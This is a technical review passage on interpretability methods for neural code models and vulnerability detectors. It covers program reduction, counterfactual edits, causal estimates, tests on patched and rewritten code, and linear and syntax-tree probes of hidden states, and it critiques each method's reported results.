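$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP + FN}$$

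Here $TP$ is the number of vulnerable functions flagged, $FN$ is the number missed, and $TP'$ is the number of those flagged whose snippet still contains the bug.

They trained a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph neural network on three datasets. s-bAbI consists of generated C programs with buffer overflows, and Juliet is a synthetic test suite with many types of bug. The third dataset contains 6,728 functions from real projects on GitHub, such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The table gives the range across the three networks, and its last column is signal-aware recall divided by recall.

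| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Share of detections whose snippet keeps the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95–100% | 58–63% | 61–63% |
| Juliet | 99–100% | 76–77% | 77% |
| GitHub | 55–70% | 46–61% | 84–87% |

Suneja and colleagues summarise this as a drop from the high 90s to below 60, but that describes only two of the networks on s-bAbI. The drop is much smaller on real code, though this doesn't mean the detectors were better at recognising real bugs, since they classified only 57–60% of the GitHub functions correctly.

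A snippet can also keep its bug by accident. P2IM could shorten more than 85% of the functions in every dataset, but it removed only 39–46% of their tokens on average, mainly because the code would not compile after further deletions. A snippet with over half of the original code may well contain the bug whether or not the detector needs it. For the convolutional network on GitHub, compilation failures prevented P2IM from shortening 13% of the detected functions, so those functions still contain their bugs.

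It can even be unclear whether a bug has survived the reduction. The reduced C function no longer has the faulty comparison, but `return buf[i]` can still read outside the array, now for any value of i that is too large. A checker that looks for the same type of error on the same line would find this error, which would count as evidence that the detector recognised the bug, even though the detector flagged the reduced function without `<=` in it.

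One of the paper's examples raises a similar question. The original Juliet function copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced snippet omits the copying statement, and the loop around it has become `for (;;)`. The convolutional network still flags the snippet, which Suneja and colleagues count as an error because the overflow is gone, but the infinite loop is also a flaw.

### How little code the models needed

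Shortly afterwards, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) applied delta debugging to models for two other tasks. Code2Vec and Code2Seq, which represent a method by paths through its syntax tree, predicted the names of Java methods. A recurrent network and a transformer looked for misused variables in Python functions and pointed to the correct variable.

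The naming models need code that a parser accepts, so candidates had to parse but did not have to compile. The other two models accept any sequence of tokens, so their candidates only had to keep every occurrence of a variable, because the models' answers point to these positions. The table shows averages per program for correct predictions.

| Model | Candidates tried | Candidates that parsed | Candidates that kept the prediction | Removable tokens deleted |
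|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 351 | 37 | 34 | 62% |
| Code2Seq | 355 | 38 | 34 | 61% |
| Recurrent network | 237 | not required | 31 | 94% |
| Transformer | 241 | not required | 30 | 89% |

About nine in ten of the candidates that parsed kept the predicted name. So for Code2Vec and Code2Seq, Java's grammar limited the reduction far more than changes in the prediction did. Programs with wrong predictions shrank about as much as programs with correct ones.

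For example, Code2Vec correctly named a method in an Android app `onCreate`, and a character-level reduction ended with `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The reduction deleted everything specific to Android, as well as the keyword `super`, which shows that the call goes to a parent class. A programmer could have used either clue to work out the name, but Code2Vec needed only a call to a method with the same name.

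Reducing the same buggy function could leave different evidence for each of the two variable-misuse models. In one function, the programmer should have passed `name` to a call but passed `mtime`, which gets its value only later. The recurrent network's snippet centred on the call, while the transformer's kept the later assignment to `mtime`. Both are sensible clues, but Rabin and colleagues call them shortcuts because the models' confidence was just as high when almost all the surrounding code was missing.

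They also compared each snippet with an equal number of high-attention tokens from the same program. The two sets overlapped by 64% for Code2Vec, 73% for Code2Seq and 86% for the transformer. For Code2Vec, the snippet held about 38% of the program's tokens, so a random set of the same size would overlap with it by roughly 38%, which puts the observed overlap about 26 percentage points above chance.

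Reduction works best when a prediction depends on a few specific tokens. If a model based its prediction on the number of lines in a program, the search would stop early and leave a long snippet, with no obvious reason why any part of it was kept.

### Following the grammar

Plain delta debugging wastes most of its tests because it cuts the program at arbitrary points. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaces it with Perses, an existing tool that deletes whole branches of a parse tree. Perses deletes a branch only if the grammar allows it and the prediction stays the same. Since one deletion can make another possible, it repeats the search until no single remaining branch can be removed. The resulting program is called 1-tree-minimal.

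In the C function, such a tool could remove the extra pair of braces in one step. Once line 2 is gone, it could also remove the unused parameter `unsigned n` and its comma. But a program that follows the grammar may still not compile. Deleting the parameter `unsigned i` would leave a program that parses but uses an undeclared variable.

In the comparison on Code2Vec and Code2Seq, only about 10% of the candidates from delta debugging were valid, compared with all of those from Perses. Perses also removed 20% more tokens on average, with 70% fewer steps and in half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, Perses took about 8 minutes and delta debugging took about 17.

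The choice of reducer also changed the explanation, even when the model and prediction were the same. For a method that Code2Seq correctly named `main`, the character-level reduction kept an identifier `Main` in the body, the token-level reduction pointed to the argument `args`, and Perses pointed to the method's signature. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour regard these explanations as complementary, which is reasonable as long as nobody presents one of them as the only reason for the prediction.

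They also renamed variables to test whether the snippets contained the important ones. Renaming a variable changed Code2Seq's prediction in 14% of cases for the original programs and 65% for the Perses snippets. They take this as evidence that the remaining variables matter. But a minimal snippet is by design one deletion away from a different prediction or an invalid program, so it would probably be more fragile than a full program even if the search had kept the wrong variables.

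### Non-monotonic predictions

Delta debugging works best when the condition it tests is monotonic. Here, that would mean that if a fragment keeps the prediction, so does every larger part of the program containing it. In *WheaCha*, Wang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this for a neural network. For example, Code2Vec's confidence in `onCreate` fell to 0.46 during the reduction, then rose to 0.86 after further deletions.

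Deleting one element at a time can stop the search too early. Wang and colleagues used delta debugging on a Java method for which seq-GNN predicted the name `addItem`. `mItems.add()` alone is enough to produce that prediction, but the search stopped at `size(); return; mItems.add(position);` because deleting `size`, `return` or `position` separately changed the prediction. The snippet was 1-minimal, yet those three of its five elements could be removed together without changing the prediction.

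A token can therefore remain in a snippet only because removing it disrupts the model's prediction. Suneja and colleagues found a similar case in a C function with a buffer overflow. Shortening the condition `b < a` to `b` left the overflow in place, but their graph network no longer flagged the function. A reduction might keep `< a` for this reason, and a reader could mistake it for part of the evidence.

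Wang and colleagues also argue that keeping the prediction is too weak a condition for an explanation. They require a snippet $S$ of a program $P$ to pass two tests:

$$M(S) = M(P) \quad \text{(sufficient)}, \qquad M(P \setminus S) \neq M(P) \quad \text{(necessary)}$$

$M$ is the model's prediction, and $P \setminus S$ is the program without the snippet. In the `addItem` example, the statement `log("Add item;")` is sufficient, because seq-GNN predicts the same name from it alone. It isn't necessary, because deleting it from the full method hardly changes the prediction. The expression `mItems.add()` is both sufficient and necessary. Wang and colleagues report that deleting the snippets found by Rabin and colleagues' technique almost never changes the original prediction, so those snippets are usually sufficient but not necessary.

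A whole program passes both tests trivially, so the definition also requires the snippet to be the smallest one that passes. The search starts with single statements, then tries pairs and larger combinations. For over a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. It then deletes expressions within those statements or replaces names with words absent from the model's training data. The final snippets averaged 6 to 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging with the same two tests. Many contained only a name. In one case, the identifier `swapped` was enough for a model to name a method `sort`.

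The necessary test also changes how redundant code is handled. If either occurrence of `buf` is enough for the label, neither passes the test alone, because deleting one leaves the other. The smallest snippet that passes both tests contains both occurrences, whereas plain delta debugging would report only one.

Because fragments like these fall outside the training distribution, Wang and colleagues checked their results by retraining the models on such fragments, with labels confirmed by students and professional developers. The retrained models gave the same snippet for 92–97% of programs, compared with 38–46% for the method of Rabin and colleagues. The comparison may favour *WheaCha*, though, because its search generated the fragments used for retraining.

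### What a bug-free snippet shows

The two tests help interpret P2IM's results. Suppose a detector flags any function that contains either the faulty comparison on line 2 or a parameter called `buf`. Delta debugging could delete the whole body of the C function, because the parameter name would still trigger the label. P2IM would then count the detection as unrelated to the bug. But if someone renamed `buf` throughout the original function, the detector would still flag it because of the comparison.

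The bug-free snippet therefore shows that the detector can reach its label without the bug, but not that the bug played no part in the original prediction. Correcting only the comparison in the full function wouldn't settle this either, because the name `buf` would keep the label unchanged. One would have to change both the comparison and the name, and compare the results.

This complicates the claim by Suneja and colleagues that signal-aware recall is an upper bound, because the measure can also underestimate a detector. A detector that responds to both the bug and a harmless cue loses credit whenever the search happens to delete the bug and keep the cue. Their argument is right for snippets that keep the bug, where the detector gets credit even though a smaller snippet without the bug might also keep the prediction.

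Still, more than a third of the detections on s-bAbI end in bug-free snippets, which are false alarms, so the networks probably learned other cues besides the overflows themselves. It is less clear how often these cues would cause false alarms on ordinary functions. The networks classified 97.5–99.6% of the s-bAbI test functions correctly, and about half of the test functions were safe, so the cues seldom misled them within that dataset. The networks could be much less reliable on code from another source, where a name or a type of loop may no longer be associated with a bug.

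### Rationales for generated code

The methods so far reduce a program to explain a single label or a short answer. CodeQ, the framework behind the global explanations of Khati and colleagues, deals with generated code instead. They presented it at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2026. CodeQ builds each token's rationale, the small set of earlier tokens that is enough to predict it, up from nothing instead of deleting from the full text. At each step, it adds the token that raises the probability of the target token $w_t$ the most:

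$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Big\{\arg\max_{j}\; p\big(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}\big)\Big\}$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is the set after $k$ steps, and $j$ ranges over the earlier tokens not yet in it. To explain the `<=` on line 2, the search might choose "most" from the request, then `if`, and stop if those two were enough to keep the prediction.

This greedy search is fast, but it can miss the smallest set. If two tokens help only in combination, neither looks useful on its own, so the search may add several weaker tokens first. The rationales are also sufficient for the prediction but not always necessary, since the model might still predict `<=` from the rest of the text without "most" and `if`.

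Such partial inputs differ from the data the model was trained on, so Khati and colleagues trained their Python model further on inputs with half of the tokens randomly dropped. This makes its predictions on partial inputs more meaningful, but the rationales now describe the adjusted model. They could differ from the original model's rationales, just as Rabin and colleagues' snippets changed after retraining.

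CodeQ sorts the tokens into syntax categories, which Khati and colleagues call concepts, and gives words in comments and identifiers grammatical labels such as "noun". This turns a table of links between tokens into a much smaller table of links between concepts. Finally, CodeQ combines the tables from many programs, for example by taking the median for each pair of concepts. The Python results come from 400 prompts with 30 samples each. A separate analysis covers a 400-million-parameter model that writes Java tests, where the concepts are parts of the surrounding class, such as its fields and constructors.

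Khati and colleagues found that the model often relied on indentation and punctuation, and that some code structures depended mainly on earlier tokens from the same kind of structure. Tokens in generated loops, for example, relied most on existing loop tokens. They acknowledge that the mapping from tokens to labels can produce this pattern, because neighbouring tokens in the same loop often get the same label. English words in the prompt had little influence on the generated code. That may not hold for other models, since this one was small, was trained only on code, and solved 3.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt.

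They also asked 37 researchers and developers to mark the tokens they thought responsible for predictions in ten examples, five for each task. They compared the marked tokens with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens the two sets share by the number in either. The similarity was 0.074 for Python completion and 0.306 for Java tests. Most participants expected CodeQ to be useful, and 89% saw a use for it in fine-tuning models. Only 52% found the diagrams for code completion easy to read.

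Khati and colleagues assume that the rationales are accurate and interpret the low similarity as a gap between how models and humans reason. The score also depends on the sizes of the two sets. If a participant marks three tokens and the rationale contains those three and 17 others, the similarity is only 0.15, even though the rationale includes everything the participant considered important.

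## Counterfactual edits that leave a valid program

Masking and reduction often leave code that no programmer would write, so it can be unclear whether the output changed because a part was missing or because the remaining code was unnatural. A counterfactual edit avoids much of this problem by turning one valid program into another. Since both programs are valid, each has a correct answer, and the analyst can check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

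### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

A semantics-preserving edit changes a program's text but not its behaviour. For example, renaming `buf` to `list` throughout the C function leaves the flaw in place, so the detector should still label the function vulnerable. A semantics-changing edit alters the behaviour. Replacing `<=` with `<` on line 2 removes the flaw, so the label should change to "safe". The table assumes that the detector correctly labels the original function vulnerable.

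| Edit | Label afterwards | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving: rename `buf` | Vulnerable | The label doesn't depend on this name alone |
| Preserving: rename `buf` | Safe | The detector relied on a name that has no effect on behaviour |
| Changing: `<=` to `<` | Vulnerable | The detector ignored the flaw, or another cue was enough |
| Changing: `<=` to `<` | Safe | The label depended on the operator, though perhaps for a bad reason |

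The important property of an edit is whether it changes the correct answer for the model's task. Changing `return -1` to `return 0` alters the behaviour of the C function, but the function is still vulnerable. Renaming the function could reasonably change an English summary of it, even though its behaviour stays the same.

Passing only one of the tests means little, because a detector that labels everything vulnerable passes every semantics-preserving test. CodeLlama-13B came close to this when Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, asked it whether each of 25,536 C and C++ functions was vulnerable. It flagged all the vulnerable functions and nearly all the safe ones.

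Similarly, a detector that flags every function containing `<=` would pass the semantics-changing test on line 2. Two more edits to the condition would reveal the problem, because the detector would flag `!(n <= i)`, which is safe, and miss `!(i > n)`, which has the original flaw.

Redundant cues still have to be edited together. If either the faulty comparison or the name `buf` is enough for the model to predict the label, the prediction will flip only when both are changed.

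### Searching for an edit that flips the prediction

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) describes an automatic search for edits that change a model's prediction. The researchers used it on three models that check proposed code changes at Facebook. In one example, a developer replaces a call to `genStoreHandle` with a call to `genHandle`, and the model predicts that the software will become slower. The search finds that the model would not have predicted this if the new call had been `genSimple`, so the developer knows which of the new lines to look at first.

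For a program $P$, an edit $\pi$ must meet three conditions to count as an explanation:

$$M(P) \neq M(\pi(P)), \qquad G(P) \neq G(\pi(P)), \qquad \pi(P) \sim \mathcal{D}$$

Here $M$ is the model's prediction, $G$ is the correct answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of programs the model was trained on. The second condition distinguishes these explanations from adversarial examples, which are edits that make a model's prediction wrong without changing the correct answer.

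The search first hides one token at a time, has a masked language model propose replacements that fit the surrounding code, and runs the classifier on each result. If no replacement flips the prediction, the search extends the most promising candidate by one more token and tries again. Cito and colleagues added two rules after interviewing three engineers. A replacement for an identifier must apply to all its occurrences, and the method prefers explanations whose edits are close together.

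These rules make the edited code look natural, but they don't guarantee that it compiles. For instance, users complained about a replacement that called a method its class didn't have.

The search also can't check the second condition, because it has no access to the correct answer. For `<=` on line 2, the masked language model might propose `==`, which would make any array read by the function out of bounds. If this edit changed the label to "safe", the search would accept it as an explanation. Cito and colleagues argue that such cases are unlikely if the model is accurate on natural code. They add that when an explanation makes no sense to the user, this is a strong hint that the original prediction was wrong.

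This hint can be dangerous in security work. If renaming `buf` changed the C function's label to "safe", an analyst could reasonably call that explanation nonsense and dismiss the warning, even though the function is vulnerable and the detector had labelled it correctly for a bad reason.

Three Facebook engineers and researchers evaluated explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. The paper doesn't report how well they would have judged without the explanations, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped. One participant worried about confirmation bias, since people easily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

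Cito and colleagues also compared explanations with experts' reasons for judging whether a code change could spread untrusted data. For 10 of 11 code changes, at least one of the top five explanations matched the experts' reasons. But they had started with 30 changes and dropped those for which the search found no explanation of five tokens or fewer. When the search succeeded, it often found many explanations, up to 124 for one change, so a single flipped prediction rarely identifies the only thing the model depended on.

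### doCode and average effects

The search explains one prediction at a time. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, instead estimate how a type of change affects a model on average. Their technique, doCode, borrows its terms from causal inference. The treatment $T$ is the property that changes, such as whether a method is buggy ($T = 0$) or fixed ($T = 1$). The outcome $Y$ is a measure of the model's performance, mainly cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the code that actually follows. A confounder $Z$, such as the length of the method, influences both $T$ and $Y$.

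Confounders can create a difference that the treatment didn't cause. Suppose a model's cross-entropy is 1 on short methods and 2 on long ones, whether or not they contain a bug. If 75% of the buggy methods are long but only 25% of the fixed ones are, the averages are 1.75 and 1.25. The bugs seem to cost 0.5, although they have no effect. doCode corrects for this by giving both groups the same mix of lengths:

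$$p(Y \mid T=t) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t,z)\,p(z \mid t), \qquad p(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t,z)\,p(z)$$

The first formula describes the raw data and the second describes what would happen if someone set the treatment. In the example, the second gives an average of 1.5 for both groups. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two settings:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=0)]$$

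This works only under several assumptions. The analyst must draw a causal graph that includes every important confounder. Formally, given $Z$, the treatment must be independent of the outcomes the method would have in either version, $(Y^0, Y^1) \perp T \mid Z$. The data must also contain both buggy and fixed methods at each value of $Z$, or there is nothing to compare. Finally, the treatment must not affect $Z$.

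The last assumption is doubtful here. Palacio and colleagues compare buggy methods with their fixed versions, and a fix often adds a check, which makes the method longer. Adjusting for length could therefore remove some of the effect they want to measure.

Palacio and colleagues tested two recurrent networks and a small transformer, all of which they had trained on Java. For two of the models, the distributions of cross-entropy on buggy and fixed code were far apart, with Jensen–Shannon distances of 0.73 and 0.67. After adjustment for confounders, the average effects were tiny for all three models, at most 0.0003 in absolute value. They conclude that bugs did not affect the models' performance and that confounders explain the difference.

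But the two measures can disagree even without confounding. Jensen–Shannon distance measures how little two distributions overlap, whereas the average effect measures the difference between their means. Two very narrow distributions centred on 1.500 and 1.501 would have a large Jensen–Shannon distance but an average effect of only 0.001.

doCode also includes checks called refutation tests. One adds a random variable as a confounder, which shouldn't change the estimate, and another replaces the treatment with a random placebo, which should bring it close to zero. The estimates for buggy code passed. Those for removing comments did not, and Palacio and colleagues declined to draw a causal conclusion from them. Such tests can expose an unstable estimate, but passing them doesn't prove that the graph is right. A random variable, for example, can't reveal that the analyst left out a real confounder.

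### Detectors on rewritten and repaired code

Recent studies have tested larger vulnerability detectors on code with semantics-preserving edits. Li, Qi and colleagues evaluated 18 models, and the largest they fine-tuned had 34 billion parameters. Most models performed worse on rewritten code, to varying degrees. But most performed fairly well on abstracted code, which typically replaces specific names with generic placeholders, so they probably don't rely on names alone.

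Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, ran both kinds of test. They suspected that fine-tuning teaches models to recognise code that resembles vulnerable code instead of the flaw itself, a failure they call the semantic trap. They built two datasets from real C and C++ projects. Both contain the same vulnerable functions, but the safe examples are patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions in the other.

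They fine-tuned five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, once on labels alone and once with step-by-step reasoning that a stronger model had written. When trained without reasoning on unrelated safe functions, the models seemed competent, flagging 80–85% of the vulnerable functions and only 22–30% of the unrelated ones. The next table shows the results when the safe functions in the test were patched versions. Its last column gives each model's share of vulnerable functions flagged minus its share of patched functions flagged.

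| Safe functions in training | Reasoning | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 97–98% | **94–95%** | 2–3 points |
| Unrelated | Yes | 46–69% | 40–65% | 3–6 points |
| Patched versions | No | 57–78% | 46–68% | **5–11 points** |
| Patched versions | Yes | 46–60% | 41–54% | 3–7 points |

In the first row, the repair almost never changed the predicted label. Reasoning reduced these false alarms, as Huang and colleagues say, but the models also flagged far fewer vulnerable functions, so they were hardly better at telling vulnerable and patched versions apart. Training on patched versions without reasoning helped more, although these models still mostly failed to distinguish the two.

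Some of the failures may be due to mislabeled data. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that more than half of the labels in each source dataset are accurate, so many could still be wrong. A commit that fixes a vulnerability can also change functions that were never vulnerable, and a detector would be right to give both versions of such a function the same label.

The size of the repair had a small effect. In another experiment, with models trained without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 50% on the most similar pairs and 63% on the least similar. But similarity correlated only weakly with performance for all five models (−0.03 to −0.07). Huang and colleagues note that small repairs are harder for anyone to spot. The C function would be among the hard cases because its repair deletes a single character.

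The semantics-preserving test used seven types of edit, including random names, extra whitespace, comments and code that never runs. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models without reasoning and mostly by about one point or less for the reasoning models. The reasoning models' stability is less impressive given their limited ability to distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

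### Agents on transformed codebases

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewriting software can protect it from attackers. The experiments used agents, which are language models that can read files and run commands over many steps. The agents had to find a vulnerability in a real C or C++ codebase and write an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The results also show how much agents depend on the way code is written.

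They collected common types of edit from 2,047 real commits and had a language model apply 21 of these types to the codebases. They then ran each project's tests and checked that a known input still triggered the vulnerability. Across six agents, the average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the transformed code. The table shows the three most harmful edits and two of the least harmful.

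| Transformation | Mean relative drop in success | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace raw pointers with objects that free their own memory | **62.7%** | 368 |
| Replace fixed-size buffers with containers | 57.9% | 311 |
| Move shared code into an abstract base class | 55.7% | 1,422 |
| Replace branches with a lookup table | 20.9% | 2,153 |
| Add locks around shared data | 4.0% | 770 |

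The number of changed lines didn't determine the damage. The figure for locks is low partly because two agents improved. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, a large relative gain. Comparing the average success rates before and after gives a drop of 18% instead. The exact ranking may not be reliable, because the analysis of edit sizes used only 17 or 18 samples per transformation.

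Zhu and colleagues also tried six artificial edits on the strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex software, which succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code. Reformatting the code and replacing if-else with switch made no real difference, but renaming identifiers reduced its success rate to 23.3%. They then let the agent rewrite the code before looking for the vulnerability and told it which transformation they had used. It regained 25.9 percentage points on average for the artificial edits, but only 3.5 for the natural ones.

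Pointers and buffers are central to memory errors, so rewriting them may make a vulnerability harder for a human expert to find too. The agents' failures therefore don't establish that irrelevant details misled them. Not all the edits strictly preserve semantics, either. Adding a check before a memory operation can change what a program does on some inputs, even if the program still passes the project's tests.

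The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the drop. Zhu and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If success varies between equivalent versions of a program, this selects originals that happen to suit the agent, and other versions will tend to be harder. This would explain why, in a test on four tasks, success also fell in every case when they reversed four of the transformations, for example by moving code out of shared functions instead of into them. But selection can't explain everything, since reformatting caused no drop.

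A small edit can have a large effect on an agent. Two neighbouring versions of Mongoose, a networking library, differed only in that the later one moved some code into a helper function in another file. The agent found the vulnerability in the earlier version. In the later one, it didn't connect the two function calls involved, followed a false lead and ran out of budget. Because the failure came from a long chain of decisions, it doesn't show that the helper function itself was important to the model.

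### Isolating the cause of a change

Even a simple edit usually changes several things. Renaming `buf` to `request_buffer` adds meaning, probably splits the name into more tokens, and shifts everything after it. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so in a long function the new name could push the vulnerable line out of the input. *TokDrift* showed that a single added space can change a model's output by changing the tokens.

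It helps to try several new names, including some with the same number of tokens as the original, and to rename another variable for comparison. If the output changes only when `buf` is renamed, the name itself is the likely cause. Zhu and colleagues note that confusing names can mislead a model, so a failure after renaming may come from the new name rather than the loss of the old one.

Average effects can also hide opposite responses. If renaming raises the detector's output by 0.3 for half of the functions and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the name affects every output. Similarly, doCode's near-zero average effect for bugs doesn't show that the bug in a particular method had no effect on the model's output. To explain one output, the analyst has to edit the program the model was given.

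A well-controlled edit can show that the output depends on the name `buf`, but not how the network uses it. The detector might react to the name in the first layer, or combine it with `buf[i]` on line 3 in a much later layer. Renaming the variable would give the same result in both cases, and telling them apart requires access to the hidden states.

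## Probes: what can be read from hidden states

Researchers can test whether a code model's hidden states contain information about a bug by training a probe to predict the bug from those states, leaving the code model unchanged. Accurate predictions show that the information is there, although the probe may be relying on superficial cues.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose the property is "this access is out of bounds". The researcher collects C functions that read from arrays and runs each one through the code model. For every access, they save one hidden state $h$ from a chosen layer, such as the vector at the closing bracket of `buf[i]`. Each vector gets a label $y$, which is 1 if some input makes the access fall outside the array and 0 otherwise. The most common probe is logistic regression, which gives each entry of the hidden state a weight:

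$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $k$ runs over the training examples. The last term discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual examples. The researcher then tests the probe on functions that it has never seen.

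In a toy version with two-entry hidden states, w = (3, −1) and b = −1.2. If the hidden state for the C function is (1.0, 0.4), the raw score is 3 − 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.4, and the probability of an out-of-bounds access is 0.80. If changing `<=` to `<` moves the hidden state to (0.5, 0.5), the raw score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45.

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and scores a new program by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction:

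$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{d \cdot h}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The information in a hidden state depends on its position. In a left-to-right model, the vector at `<=` on line 2 can't contain anything about the access on line 3, because the model hasn't processed that line yet. The vector at the closing bracket can draw on both lines. Even there, nothing in the function specifies that `buf` has n elements, so any prediction of its length would have to rely on the names and common practice.

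Researchers have to choose which layer to probe, and they often average the hidden-state vectors over a whole function instead of using the vector at one position. They should make these choices on separate validation data, since picking the layer with the best test score makes the probe look better than it is.

### From a property to input tokens

A probability of 0.80 describes the access but doesn't assign credit to any token, so a probe alone doesn't produce an attribution. The probe also doesn't show that the code model uses the information. Testing that requires intervening on the hidden states. There are three ways to connect the probe's output with the input.

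One option is to apply the probe at every position and see where the score rises. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a related design, in which a probe intended to locate faulty lines receives the sequence of hidden states for each generated line. In the C function, the score might stay low until the closing bracket of `buf[i]`, because the array access is incomplete until then. A heat map would then highlight line 3, even if the score depended on the operator on line 2.

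A linear probe on averaged hidden states seems to offer an even neater answer, because its score splits exactly into one term per position:

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + b = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot h_i$$

But these terms belong to hidden states, and each hidden state already mixes information from several tokens. For example, a large term at a semicolon could come from information about a `<=` elsewhere in the code.

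A gradient or masking method can also use the probe's raw score as its target. The resulting attribution explains the probe's score, and only the part of the network below the chosen layer affects that score. The detector's own label could depend on different tokens.

The simplest way is to edit the program and rerun the probe, as in the toy example, where changing `<=` to `<` lowered the raw score by 1.6. The usual controls for edits still apply, because renaming a variable also changes the hidden states and might change the score as much.

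### Recovering the syntax tree

The first probes of code models tested for fairly simple properties. Karmakar and Robbes (2021) showed that hidden states could predict a program's length and its cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths run through it. Troshin and Chirkova (2022) extended this to more models and tasks, including predicting a token's depth in the syntax tree. Wan and colleagues recovered the shape of a simplified syntax tree, but not the names of its nodes.

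Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover the whole tree, labels included. They first convert it into a binary tree, in which every branching node has two children, by adding dummy nodes where necessary. They then give each pair of neighbouring tokens a distance, which is the height of the lowest node that contains both. For `return buf[i];` the distances are:

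| Neighbouring tokens | `return`, `buf` | `buf`, `[` | `[`, `i` | `i`, `]` | `]`, `;` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

These numbers are enough to rebuild the tree's shape. Splitting at the largest distance separates `return` from the rest. Splitting at the next largest separates `buf[i]` from the semicolon, and `buf[i]` is then split in the same way. The shape depends only on how the distances rank by size. Two lists of labels supply the node names.

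The probe has to predict these distances from the hidden states $h_i$, which have 768 entries. It learns a matrix $B$ that projects them onto a smaller space, with 128 dimensions in the main experiments, and uses the squared distance between neighbouring tokens there:

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the probe to put the predicted distances in the right order. The probe labels the nodes by comparing the projected vectors with a learned vector for each possible label.

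For each programming language, the probe was trained on 20,000 code snippets. The table shows its F1 score for each model's best layer. A predicted node counts as correct only if its type and its first and last tokens all match the real tree.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | **75.5** | **72.0** | **82.2** |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
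| RoBERTa (trained on English) | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| CodeBERT's embeddings with random layers | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |

The last row is a baseline, a network whose layers have random parameters. If the probe had learned to parse by itself, it should have done nearly as well on this network as on the trained models. The large gap suggests that the probe depends on something the trained models provide. The best scores came from middle layers and from projections with 64 to 128 dimensions, which Hernández López and colleagues take as evidence that the models store syntax compactly.

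RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, beat CodeBERTa, a code model, on two of the three languages. A model can therefore score high without having learned a programming language's grammar. Training on English may produce hidden states that encode punctuation and grouping, and the probe could learn from its 20,000 snippets how to turn these into syntax nodes. Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show which nodes are missing. It could be high even if the probe did badly on the relations between operators and identifiers, which Anand and colleagues found largely missing from attention.

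### Testing what the probe learned by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how easily a probe learns a task by itself. They give each word a random label and use the same label wherever the word appears. In code, `buf` might always be class 1 and `return` always class 0. The model can't have learned these labels during its own training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

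$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Suppose a large probe predicts syntactic roles with 95% accuracy and control labels with 90%, while a linear probe gets 92% and 60%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, is 32 points instead of 5, so its accuracy on syntactic roles is better evidence about the hidden states. Programs repeat keywords and identifiers so often that there is a serious risk of a probe memorising their labels.

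Control tasks are less useful for labels that describe a whole function. If each function gets its own random label, the probe can't predict the labels of unseen functions, so its control accuracy will be near chance however powerful it is. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that its vulnerability probes meet the control-task requirement by construction, because they compare code within one language and one type of weakness. This removes some misleading cues, but it doesn't measure how easily the probe learns random labels.

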